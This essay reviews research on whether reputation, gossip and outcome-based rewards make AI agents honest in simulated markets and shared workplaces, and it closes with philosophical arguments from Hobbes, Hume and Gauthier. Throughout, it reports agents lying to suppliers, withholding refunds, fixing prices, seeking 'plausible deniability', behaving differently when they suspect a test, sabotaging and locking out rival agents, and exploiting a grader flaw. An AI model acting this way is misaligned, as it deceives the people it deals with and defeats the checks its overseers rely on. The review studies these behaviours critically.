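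Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. Their figures only partly support this. Llama did worst when grouped with Claude agents, which made the fewest false announcements. Claude's orders also matched Llama's announcements more often than Llama's orders matched Claude's. In all-Llama groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish even after everyone had announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever others say, and the other models take advantage of this. If so, an agent can exploit a cooperative partner without telling many lies.

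When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents only 1.53, which fits neither explanation.

An agent can also earn more than others without exploiting them. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent that announced last averaged 8.55, while the four Llama agents averaged about 0. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, which earns 0 no matter who goes to the bar, so Claude's gain did not reduce their earnings.

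When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a group, both ordered the expensive dish in almost every round and earned about 2.00. Their announcements became more truthful over time, and trust scores in some groups rose to about 4 out of 5, but earnings did not increase. The trust scores measured whether agents did what they said, not whether they did anything for each other. The agents resembled the firm in Fudenberg and colleagues' model that only ever promises low quality.

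### Gossip among strangers

In these groups, every agent saw everything and met the same partners in every round. Reputation matters more among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. According to Shi and colleagues, *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated play sustains less cooperation among language models when their partners vary.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gossip can help agents cooperate. The agents play a donation game, in which a donor can give another agent a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Each agent alternates between the roles of donor and recipient, but no two agents meet more than once, so the recipient can never repay the donor. Only the two participants see what the donor did, but the recipient then posts a public message about it.

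If everyone helps only those who have never refused to help, and recipients report truthfully, helping is in each agent's interest when the discount factor is at least c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. This is the same threshold as for direct reciprocity. Zhu and colleagues prove that without these reports, the only equilibrium is one in which everyone refuses, however patient the agents are. If all agents know which round is the last, everyone refuses even when all conduct is public.

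Even with gossip, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse to cooperate, and the cooperative equilibrium depends on recipients telling the truth. Sending a message does not reduce a recipient's payoff, and the two agents never meet again, so the recipient has little to gain from either an accurate or a false report. Zhu and colleagues' theory therefore does not explain why an agent would gossip honestly, and neither did the earlier models of reputation.

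In the experiments, eight language models had the goal of maximising their own long-term earnings. Before donating, an agent could read all the gossip so far. After receiving or being refused help, it described the donor's conduct in one of five tones, ranging from approving to harshly critical. Gossip consistently increased cooperation compared with agents that had the same goal but could not gossip. Agents also used it to identify newcomers that always refused to help, and stopped helping them. Cooperation continued when some reports were missing or false, because agents could compare several reports about the same donor and check them against their own experience.

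The agents' goal was selfish with or without gossip, so the increase did not come from asking them to be kind. But the designers asked every recipient to judge the donor and gave them a scale of tones to use. In some versions, the prompt also gave agents the conclusions of the equilibrium analysis, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that helping was in their interest. Agents without such a system might not start gossiping.

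Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models cooperated when it benefited them and refused when it did not, whereas chat models often helped even when they had nothing to gain. On this view, earlier reasoning models free-rode because the games gave them little reason to contribute, and better reasoning can support cooperation where reputations matter. Not all chat models helped, though. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini donated 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated.

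### Experts who know more than their customers

Some lies are hard to discover even afterwards. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheap one would have been enough. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both the experts and the customers. Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a small or a big problem. Only the expert can tell which. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who hires no expert gets 1.6.

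With no rules, an expert can cheat in three ways: give the small treatment for a big problem, give the big treatment for a small problem, or charge for the big treatment after giving the small one. In theory, customers should expect to be cheated and pay no more than 3. Experts then always give the small treatment and earn 1. Customers earn 2 on average, because half of them have a big problem that the small treatment doesn't fix.

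Erlei and Meub varied the rules and the experts' instructions separately. Under the verifiability rule, customers can see which treatment they received and pay the price listed for it. An expert can signal honesty by charging 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, because it then earns 1 on either treatment and so has no reason to prescribe the wrong one. Customers should seek out these prices and earn 5 on average. Under the liability rule, the expert has to solve the problem.

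In single-round markets, customers mostly stayed away unless experts were liable or were instructed to value everyone's total earnings. Over sixteen rounds, falling prices brought most customers in, but the experts kept cheating them. Verifiability did not help, because customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the difference between an expert's two prices, which was a sign of its incentives.

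Reputation did not help much either. In half of the sixteen-round markets, customers could recognise an expert that had treated them before. This often slightly reduced overcharging and the use of small treatments for big problems, but it increased unnecessary big treatments. It had no consistent effect on the combined earnings of experts and customers.

This may be because customers can detect too little treatment but not too much. The big treatment always works, so a customer whose problem remains knows that the expert gave the wrong treatment. A customer who received an unnecessary big treatment sees only that the problem is gone. An expert that wants customers to return is therefore safest if it treats too much, and if it really gives the big treatment, it is no longer overcharging when it asks for the higher price. This fits the theory of imperfect monitoring, in which reputation rewards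 honesty about what the other side can check.

The instructions had a far larger effect. Experts given no goal intended to cheat, as did those told to serve themselves. Experts told to value total earnings rarely cheated. Those told to dislike unequal earnings also rarely cheated, but they gave many unnecessary treatments. Customers got most of the benefit of this honesty. The experts told to value total earnings sometimes charged ruinously low prices, so the most honest experts did not earn the most.

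But this was a poor test of whether reputation can make selfish agents honest. The agents knew that there would be sixteen rounds, and customers could not learn about one another's experiences. Under these conditions, theory predicts that reputation will have no effect on self-interested experts. Reputation worked among Zhu and colleagues' gossiping agents, which had a public record and no known final round. Reputation also helped less consistently among the GPT-5.1 agents than among people in earlier experiments with the same market.

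The customers' failure to think about the experts' incentives fits a wider pattern. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. In a passage that Machine quotes in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the company adds that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives. But the models lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". This matters for reputation, which can discipline a liar only if the other agents use what they know about it.

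### Trading real goods

Nobody outside the simulation gained or lost anything in these experiments, but Anthropic has run two small markets in which its Claude models traded goods that belonged to its employees. In the first, Project Deal, 69 people in the San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that the agents then closed 186 deals without human involvement, and the employees exchanged the items afterward. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company ran four versions of the market in parallel, two with only its Opus model and two with a mixture of Opus and the smaller Haiku, and did not reveal until the end which one would count.

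The second market, described in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agents predicted their preferences. The agents put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

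Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent can honestly report what it believes its owner wants and still be wrong. A longer interview with the owner might correct such a mistake, but reputation and punishment would not.

Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Erlei and Meub found that instructions mattered most, but their instructions changed what the experts were trying to achieve, and they measured cheating rather than how well agents bargained. Instructions that change an agent's goals can affect whether it cheats, even if instructions on how to negotiate do little for its results.

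Project Swap also offers little evidence on whether an outcome reward would keep traders honest. The participants were colleagues who could complain to one another, and they were only exchanging books. A company whose agent buys from strangers has more to gain from lying and less reason to worry about facing the seller afterwards.

### Whether more information helps everyone

*Who Should Know What?*, a study from November 2026, found that having agents reveal everything made a market less efficient. Honesty doesn't require full disclosure, since a buyer can decline to state the highest price it would pay without saying anything false. A rule that rewards agents for revealing more could therefore make a market less efficient without making the agents more truthful.

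Agents also say false things with no obvious strategic purpose. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulations of everyday tasks in which several users share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

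Most of the remedies that worked changed how the agents were organised. When agents shared a budget, designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved results. In the food-order simulation, requiring agents to read their messages before they could place an order fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

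## Simulated businesses and shared workplaces: whether misconduct pays

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, and the company scores it only on its final bank balance. Agents can gain more from lying in this simulation than in Project Swap, because one lie to a supplier can save money for months.

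### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, and moves deliveries from a storage room into the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week, among other things. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

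Some suppliers overcharge, or offer good terms and then change them. Deliveries can arrive late, a reliable supplier can close down, and customers can demand a refund at any time. An agent can respond honestly, or it can invent a competing quote or promise a refund and never send it.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email each other, trade goods or agree on prices. Andon Labs still scores each agent on its own balance.

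The instructions strongly emphasise profit. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes the line "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". This resembles an outcome reward, but Andon Labs tests finished models and doesn't train them on their balances, so no model has learned from these runs that lying is profitable. A model that lies in them may have worked out that a lie would help, or may have taken the instructions as permission.

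### Profit and conduct, model by model

The table compares the average final balances of eight models with what is known about their conduct. Most of the information comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the company's leaderboard. The information on two older models' conduct comes from Claude World, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and dataqbs (2026), a website that summarised an interview with the company's founders. Each average covers five or six runs in which the model had no competitors.

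| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived suppliers and customers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
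| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused to collude, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, withheld a promised refund, fixed a price with a rival |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

The two models with clean records are at the top and bottom of the table. GPT-6 Astra earned more than every model here that lied, so an agent doesn't have to lie to do well in this simulation. By mid-November 2026, only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it, with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

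But Astra's success doesn't show that honesty earned it anything, because the models also differ in skill. Andon Labs finds that the best performers work steadily all year and buy goods cheaply, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. A more capable model will tend to do both better whether or not it lies. Astra might have earned even more if it had lied, and GPT-6 Sol's lies may not have increased its earnings.

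Comparing models from the same company partly controls for skill, but the results are mixed. GPT-6 Sol is the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. It earned 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but $1,087 less than Astra, which was honest. The gap with Astra barely exceeds the leaderboard's margin of ±$1,074 for Astra's average. Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 did not fix prices. It earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, which is within the margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5.

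Price-fixing cannot explain the gap between those two models, because neither had competitors to collude with in the runs that produced these balances. A TechCrunch post, shared by LampLighter (2026) in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, said that Opus 5 "lied and colluded its way" to the top. Lies to suppliers may have helped it get there, but its cartels in the Arena added nothing to the $11,182 balance.

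The Arena results do not isolate the effect of honesty either, because all three competitors, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 and $7,930 for the other two. According to dataqbs, GPT-5.5 won an earlier competition with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers. But Opus 4.7 earned $3,413 more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a machine alone, so the ranking of the two models depends on the setting.

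The table also doesn't show how often each model misbehaved. A model that told one lie in six years of simulated trading and a model that lied to every supplier would both appear as having lied to suppliers.

Lying models could still spread for reasons unrelated to their lies, such as price. A simulated year with Astra costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, while a year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104. After those fees, Astra's profit lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381. A business that wanted nearly the same profit for an eighth of the fees would choose GPT-6 Sol, the dishonest model.

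### What one lie earned

A single lie with a recorded result is more direct evidence of whether lying pays than a year's total. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window (the text it can currently draw on), or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This excludes honest mistakes, such as the prices that models often misremember.

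On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It had asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that false quote.

The lie appears to have saved 35 cents per soda. If the machine sold ten sodas a day and the price held for the remaining 360 days or so, the saving would be about $1,260, or 14 percent of Opus 5.5's average balance. But the lie itself saved only the difference between $1.00 and the price the new supplier would have offered an honest buyer. If an honest request would have brought the price down to $1.10, the lie saved 10 cents per soda, or about $360 over the year.

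A plain request for $1.00 had already failed with the first supplier, which suggests that the lie helped, but the two suppliers may have had different lowest prices. Restarting the run from the same point many times, with an honest email in some runs and the false quote in others, would show how much of the saving came from the lie.

Other lies followed the same pattern. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45.

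Bargaining skill alone can affect costs as much as these lies do. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, haggled weakly and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. Without the weak haggling, it would have paid about 29 percent less, whereas the false soda quote lowered the price by at most 26 percent. A model that lies often can therefore still pay more than an honest model that negotiates well.

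Refusing refunds seems to have brought in less. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar but never sent it. Claude World quotes a passage from the end of the year in which Opus 4.6 listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved "hundreds of dollars over the year". If that means $200 to $500, the savings were between 2.5 and 6 percent of its average balance, well within the leaderboard's margin of $1,367 for the model. A version of Opus 4.6 that paid every refund might therefore have looked no worse there.

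Some models also turned one-off misconduct into a habit. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments, which are goods a supplier has sent twice by mistake. Andon Labs doesn't train the models on their profits, but notes like this have a similar effect, because they carry a practice through the rest of the year.

### Whether suppliers would find out

Vending-Bench meets some of the conditions that should make honesty profitable. The agent can buy from the same supplier for months, and the score gives it no reason to prefer early profits, since a dollar earned in December counts as much as one earned in January. Knowing when the year ends could encourage the agent to lie in the last weeks, but it cannot explain a lie on day 6, when almost the whole year remains.

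Detection and punishment are much weaker. Andon Labs says the simulation includes suppliers that exploit the agent, late deliveries, closures and demands for refunds. These problems can affect honest and dishonest agents alike, and none is a response to a lie. On day 200, Opus 5.5 told the new supplier that its previous distributor had closed because the owner had retired, which would make it hard for even a suspicious supplier to check the distributor's old prices.

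Suppose, though, that the soda supplier could discover the lie and would then refuse to sell to the agent, forcing it back to its old supplier at $1.35 a soda. An honest agent paying $1.10 would save 25 cents per soda, or $900 over 360 days at ten sodas a day. The liar would save 35 cents per soda until the supplier found out, so it would need to keep the secret for 257 days to save as much. If suppliers usually learned of false quotes within six months, the honest agent would save more, unless the liar could quickly find a third supplier and repeat the lie.

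Customers have even less power over the agent. Sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and Andon Labs doesn't list the treatment of earlier customers among them. The operator of a real machine who sold expired chocolate and kept the money might lose regular customers or the machine's location. So Vending-Bench mostly tests how models behave when dishonesty is profitable and hard to detect. GPT-6 Astra's honesty in these conditions is evidence of its restraint, but provides little evidence about whether honesty pays.

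### When the agent suspects a test

An agent also has less reason to fear consequences if it believes the people it deals with aren't real. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it, calling it "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It often justified its misconduct by saying its customers were simulated.

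This weakens the benchmark as evidence about real businesses. A model that cheats simulated customers because nobody gets hurt might treat real ones properly. It might also learn to use the same excuse with real people whenever it mistakes a real business for a test. Fable 5's search for plausible deniability is troubling even if its excuse is sincere, because an agent with nothing to hide would not need deniability.

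Fable 5.2's suspicions made it cautious. According to 新智元, it recognised the test and remembered from the paper describing it that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, took customers' complaints for test questions and doubted that its trading partners were genuine. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It finished twelfth, with $9,628, though Andon Labs says its caution was only part of the reason.

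Fable 5.2's balance therefore reflects its beliefs about the test as well as its skill. The same problem affects conduct, since any model that recognises the simulation might behave well in order to pass, or badly because it believes the simulation is harmless. Neither reason would apply to an agent that was sure it was dealing with real people.

### Fixing prices

In the Arena, lower prices benefit customers but reduce the agents' earnings. GPT-6 Sol earned 27 percent less there than it did alone, Grok 4.7 earned 25 percent less, and Opus 5.5 earned 12 percent less. Some of that loss comes from sharing customers at one location and some from competing on price. Agents that agree to keep prices high can recover part of the loss.

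Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated with a rival to fix the price of bottled water, TechRadar reports, and Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice as large.

Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It still lied to suppliers, so a developer can apparently eliminate one kind of misconduct without eliminating another. Refusing to join a cartel also doesn't have to reduce profits, because if two rivals keep their prices high, the third can charge a little less and take many of their customers.

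Anthropic isolated price-fixing in a much simpler game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, they had agreed on minimum prices.

Economists call this kind of market Bertrand competition. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal costs who compete only once undercut each other until none makes a profit. If five agents pay 10 per item and agree to charge 15, each earns 5 per item on a fifth of the sales. An agent that charges 14.99 instead takes all the sales and earns almost five times as much, until the others respond.

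If the others respond by competing away all future profit, the threshold for the discount factor is

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of sellers. It is about 0.67 for three sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.875 for eight. Larger cartels therefore need more patience, because each member's share is smaller and the temptation to take the whole market is greater.

Agents also colluded after Anthropic removed all direct communication, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed every offer. The board let them see immediately when one cheated on the cartel, whereas the supplier in Vending-Bench could not check a rival's price. Seeing how others behave can make honesty profitable in the parts example, but here it makes price-fixing easier to sustain.

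Identical prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price. Copies of one model might also choose the same high price without agreeing to, because they reason alike. Anthropic discusses the result as an example of agents acting too similarly. Customers would pay the high price either way, but a regulator looking for an agreement might not find one.

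Similarity doesn't always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their earnings. The pricing result is therefore not good evidence that these agents have learned to cooperate for mutual gain. The programs in Calvano's pricing study learned from their own profits to charge high prices, while Anthropic's agents already knew enough about markets to propose a cartel in the first round.

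### Colleagues with incompatible tasks

Agents that share a workplace can interfere with each other's work even if they have no customers to exploit. Anthropic gave three copies of a model four hours to convert the same piece of software, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and they became more aggressive as the conflict continued. The real cause was their contradictory instructions, which they could have discovered by exchanging messages at the start.

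How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each one. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out by force, or the agents never reached a settlement. In some other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. When agents made peace, they often apologised, undid what they had done to hinder each other, and asked for a human to step in.

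Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but some came after an agent had used force. In a number of runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force more quickly.

Some groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest, choosing the language that produced the fastest software. This makes sense even for purely selfish agents. If three equally strong agents fight, each has a one-in-three chance of getting its way, and the fight damages everyone's work. A fair contest offers the same chance without the damage. An agent that expects to win 60 percent of fights would accept the contest only if the damage exceeded about 27 percent of the prize's value.

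The agents cooperated in the contests, but they weren't entirely candid. One agent, assigned the language Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself not to be seen choosing criteria to suit itself. The others accepted the result and gave up their own assignments.

For the losing agents, a truce meant failing at the task. Suppose a developer trained each agent with a reward of 1 if the software ended up in its assigned language and 0 otherwise. Conceding peacefully would score 0, the same as losing a destructive fight, while winning by force would score 1. Such training would favour agents good at shutting others out, unless the reward also penalised damage or the agents expected to need each other's help later.

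Even without contradictory instructions, agents can ruin a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and soon flooded the system with automatic requests, as often as thirty times a second, to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

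Each extra request slightly raises one agent's chance of getting through but slows the system for everybody, so this is a social dilemma like the fishing lake. The agents in these environments have, in Anthropic's words, "no reputation to lose". Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules might help, but its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

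### Agents that report cheating

If agents noticed misconduct and acted against it, reputation could begin to matter in shared workplaces. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example that Google DeepMind researchers found by accident while studying how a large group of agents collaborates.

The researchers gave 100 agents, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and study a shared library of every solution that had passed the automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating, on penalty of getting no credit for the solution, but only the grader enforced this.

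Within an hour, the agents had honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them got stuck and found a flaw in the grader. Its method spread through the shared library, and 27 minutes later no unsolved problems were left. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing solutions, boycotting or filing complaints.

A threat of punishment that nobody carried out failed to deter a minority of agents, but more agents acted against the cheating than took part in it. These agents had been told not to cheat, but Constantin mentions no instruction to police the others. Their response is encouraging for anyone who hopes agents will enforce rules among themselves.

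It is also just one event in one group. The cheating agents did not each discover the flaw independently, since they could copy a method from the library, so the 14 percent figure is weak evidence of how often such agents would cheat elsewhere. The response also does not show that the agents valued honesty for itself, because honest agents have a selfish reason to object when a false solution can use up a problem they might have solved.

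The shared library let the cheating spread in minutes, but it also left a public record that other agents could inspect. Keeping each agent's work private would have slowed the spread but made the cheating harder to discover. Delaying the release of solutions to the library after they passed the grader might have given the agents auditing them more time.

The reports also came too late to save the problem set. Complaints deter cheating only if someone with the power to act responds before the cheater benefits. A boycott can work without such an authority, but an agent that needs nothing from its colleagues can ignore it. An agent working alone on the last unsolved problem would lose very little if the others stopped cooperating.

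Policing also requires agents to recognise dishonesty, and models differ widely in how well they do this. In a test by Anthropic, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout told useful-sounding lies at a fixed rate. The agent got no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

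A supplier that receives a false quote has no second report to compare it with. An agent that is better at detecting lies would therefore help the supplier only if it could also ask the rival firm or check a shared record of buyers' past claims. Where such checks exist, the difference between models suggests that the same lie could fool one company's agent but not another's.

An agent that detects misconduct also has to convince the others. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. An agent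 that alone has seen a colleague cheat is in much the same position, because it has to volunteer what it knows and the others have to weigh that seriously against what they already believed.

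## Whether rewarding cooperative conduct produces honest agents

Better checks and more vigilant colleagues can make honesty the better-rewarded choice more often, but they affect only conduct that somebody can see. Suppose two buying agents have both told a supplier the truth for a year. One won't invent quotes, while the other would if it were sure the supplier couldn't check, but hasn't yet met such a case. A reward based on outcomes scores the two equally until that case comes up, so a developer can't tell from a good training record which kind of agent it has trained.

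### The Foole and the sensible knave

Philosophers have long asked the same question about people. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues with a character he calls the Foole, who accepts that people make agreements but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would serve him better. Hobbes replies that a society built on agreements will admit a known agreement-breaker only by mistake, and that nobody can sensibly rely on such mistakes for safety.

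This reply works only if people find out what the Foole is like. David Hume's "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), takes care not to be found out. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, follows the rule, and profits from the exceptions. Hume admits that such a person would be hard to convince by argument. He appeals mainly to the dislike that decent people feel for treachery, and adds that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and get caught.

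Hume's second point depends on how well the knave judges the risk of discovery. In the parts example, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.95 gains from a lie only if the chance of discovery is below about 5.3 percent. If one in ten of the lies that look safe is discovered, the buyer would do better never to lie, but if only one in a hundred is, the buyer gains by lying when it looks safe. A strict rule against lying therefore mainly suits an agent that judges the risk poorly.

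### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tries to answer the Foole by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A calculator (Gauthier's "straightforward maximiser") decides case by case whether keeping an agreement serves its interests. A cooperator (his "constrained maximiser") keeps agreements with anyone it takes to be another cooperator, even when cheating would benefit it more, and treats everyone else as a calculator would. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell someone's disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. Someone's disposition then affects which deals others offer them.

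To see when cooperators do better, we can scale the payoffs so that an agent gets 1 for cheating a cooperator and 0 for being cheated. It gets u if there is no agreement and v if both sides cooperate, where 0 < u < v < 1. A share r of the population are cooperators. When two cooperators meet, there is a probability p that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a cooperator meets a calculator, there is a probability q that it mistakes the calculator for a cooperator and gets exploited. Every other meeting ends without an agreement.

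A cooperator gains v − u whenever it meets another cooperator and they recognise each other, and loses u whenever a calculator exploits it. It therefore averages

u + rp(v − u) − (1 − r)qu.

A calculator gains 1 − u whenever it exploits a cooperator, so it averages

u + rq(1 − u).

The cooperator does better when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(v − u)].

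The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second covers the losses that calculators inflict, and it grows as cooperators become rare. Gauthier sets the payoff at 1/3 for no agreement and 2/3 for cooperation, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1/r.

| Share of cooperators | Recognition must be more frequent than exploitation by a factor of more than |
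|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

Suppose half the population are cooperators and they recognise each other in 60 percent of their meetings. If calculators exploit them in 10 percent of meetings, cooperators average 0.42 and calculators 0.37. At 20 percent both average 0.40, and at 30 percent calculators are ahead, with 0.43 against 0.38. Cooperators therefore do better only when their recognition rate is more than 3 times the exploitation rate. With the payoffs of the parts example, it has to be more than 2.5 times the exploitation rate in the same population.

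This result holds without repeated meetings or punishment, so it covers a seller whom the buyer will never see again, but it requires that others can detect an agent's disposition directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a case of perfect detection in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their institute, MIRI, ran prisoner's dilemmas between programs that could read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages, and no program can exploit FairBot.

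Nobody can read a language model's parameters that way, so a supplier has to judge an agent by its conduct, and a good calculator can imitate a cooperator. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention used-car dealers who are honest with mechanics but cheat customers who can't judge a car. Gauthier's comparison leaves out this mixed disposition, which does better than either of his two types because it earns the cooperator's gains from good judges and the calculator's gains from poor ones. Meulemans and colleagues' learning agents came to behave similarly, cooperating with one another and extorting simpler agents.

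Critics also object that even if an agent benefits from being disposed to cooperate, it still gains by cheating once the other side has delivered. This objection is serious for a person who can reconsider at that moment, but less so for a trained agent, because training fixes its disposition in advance and the agent keeps it in later cases unless it reasons its way out. Whether anyone in the training environment responds to that disposition matters more. If a simulated supplier reacts only to the agent's actions, and only when it notices them, training rewards the agent for appearing honest, whether or not it is.

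### How people came to dislike cheating

Many people keep promises even when nobody would know if they broke them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, evolution favoured promise-keeping because it earned people a good reputation. But the benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, and genes that make someone keep a promise only when their reputation is at stake were hard to evolve. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier. It sometimes disadvantages the person who has it, for example when they keep a promise to a dying friend, but it works well enough overall.

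Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training, would find the same shortcut, because an AI can keep promises when that benefits it without having anything like a sense of honour. They also point out that honour has limits even among people, since every known culture has promises but not every culture expects people to keep them to strangers. And training a model on examples of promise-keeping might produce a related preference that later diverges from promise-keeping, as the human taste for ice cream has diverged from the nutritional needs behind it.

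How well the comparison with natural selection holds depends on what the reward covers. Natural selection acted on whole lives, so the benefits of a good reputation counted even if they came late. If a developer scores each order separately, the reward leaves those benefits out.

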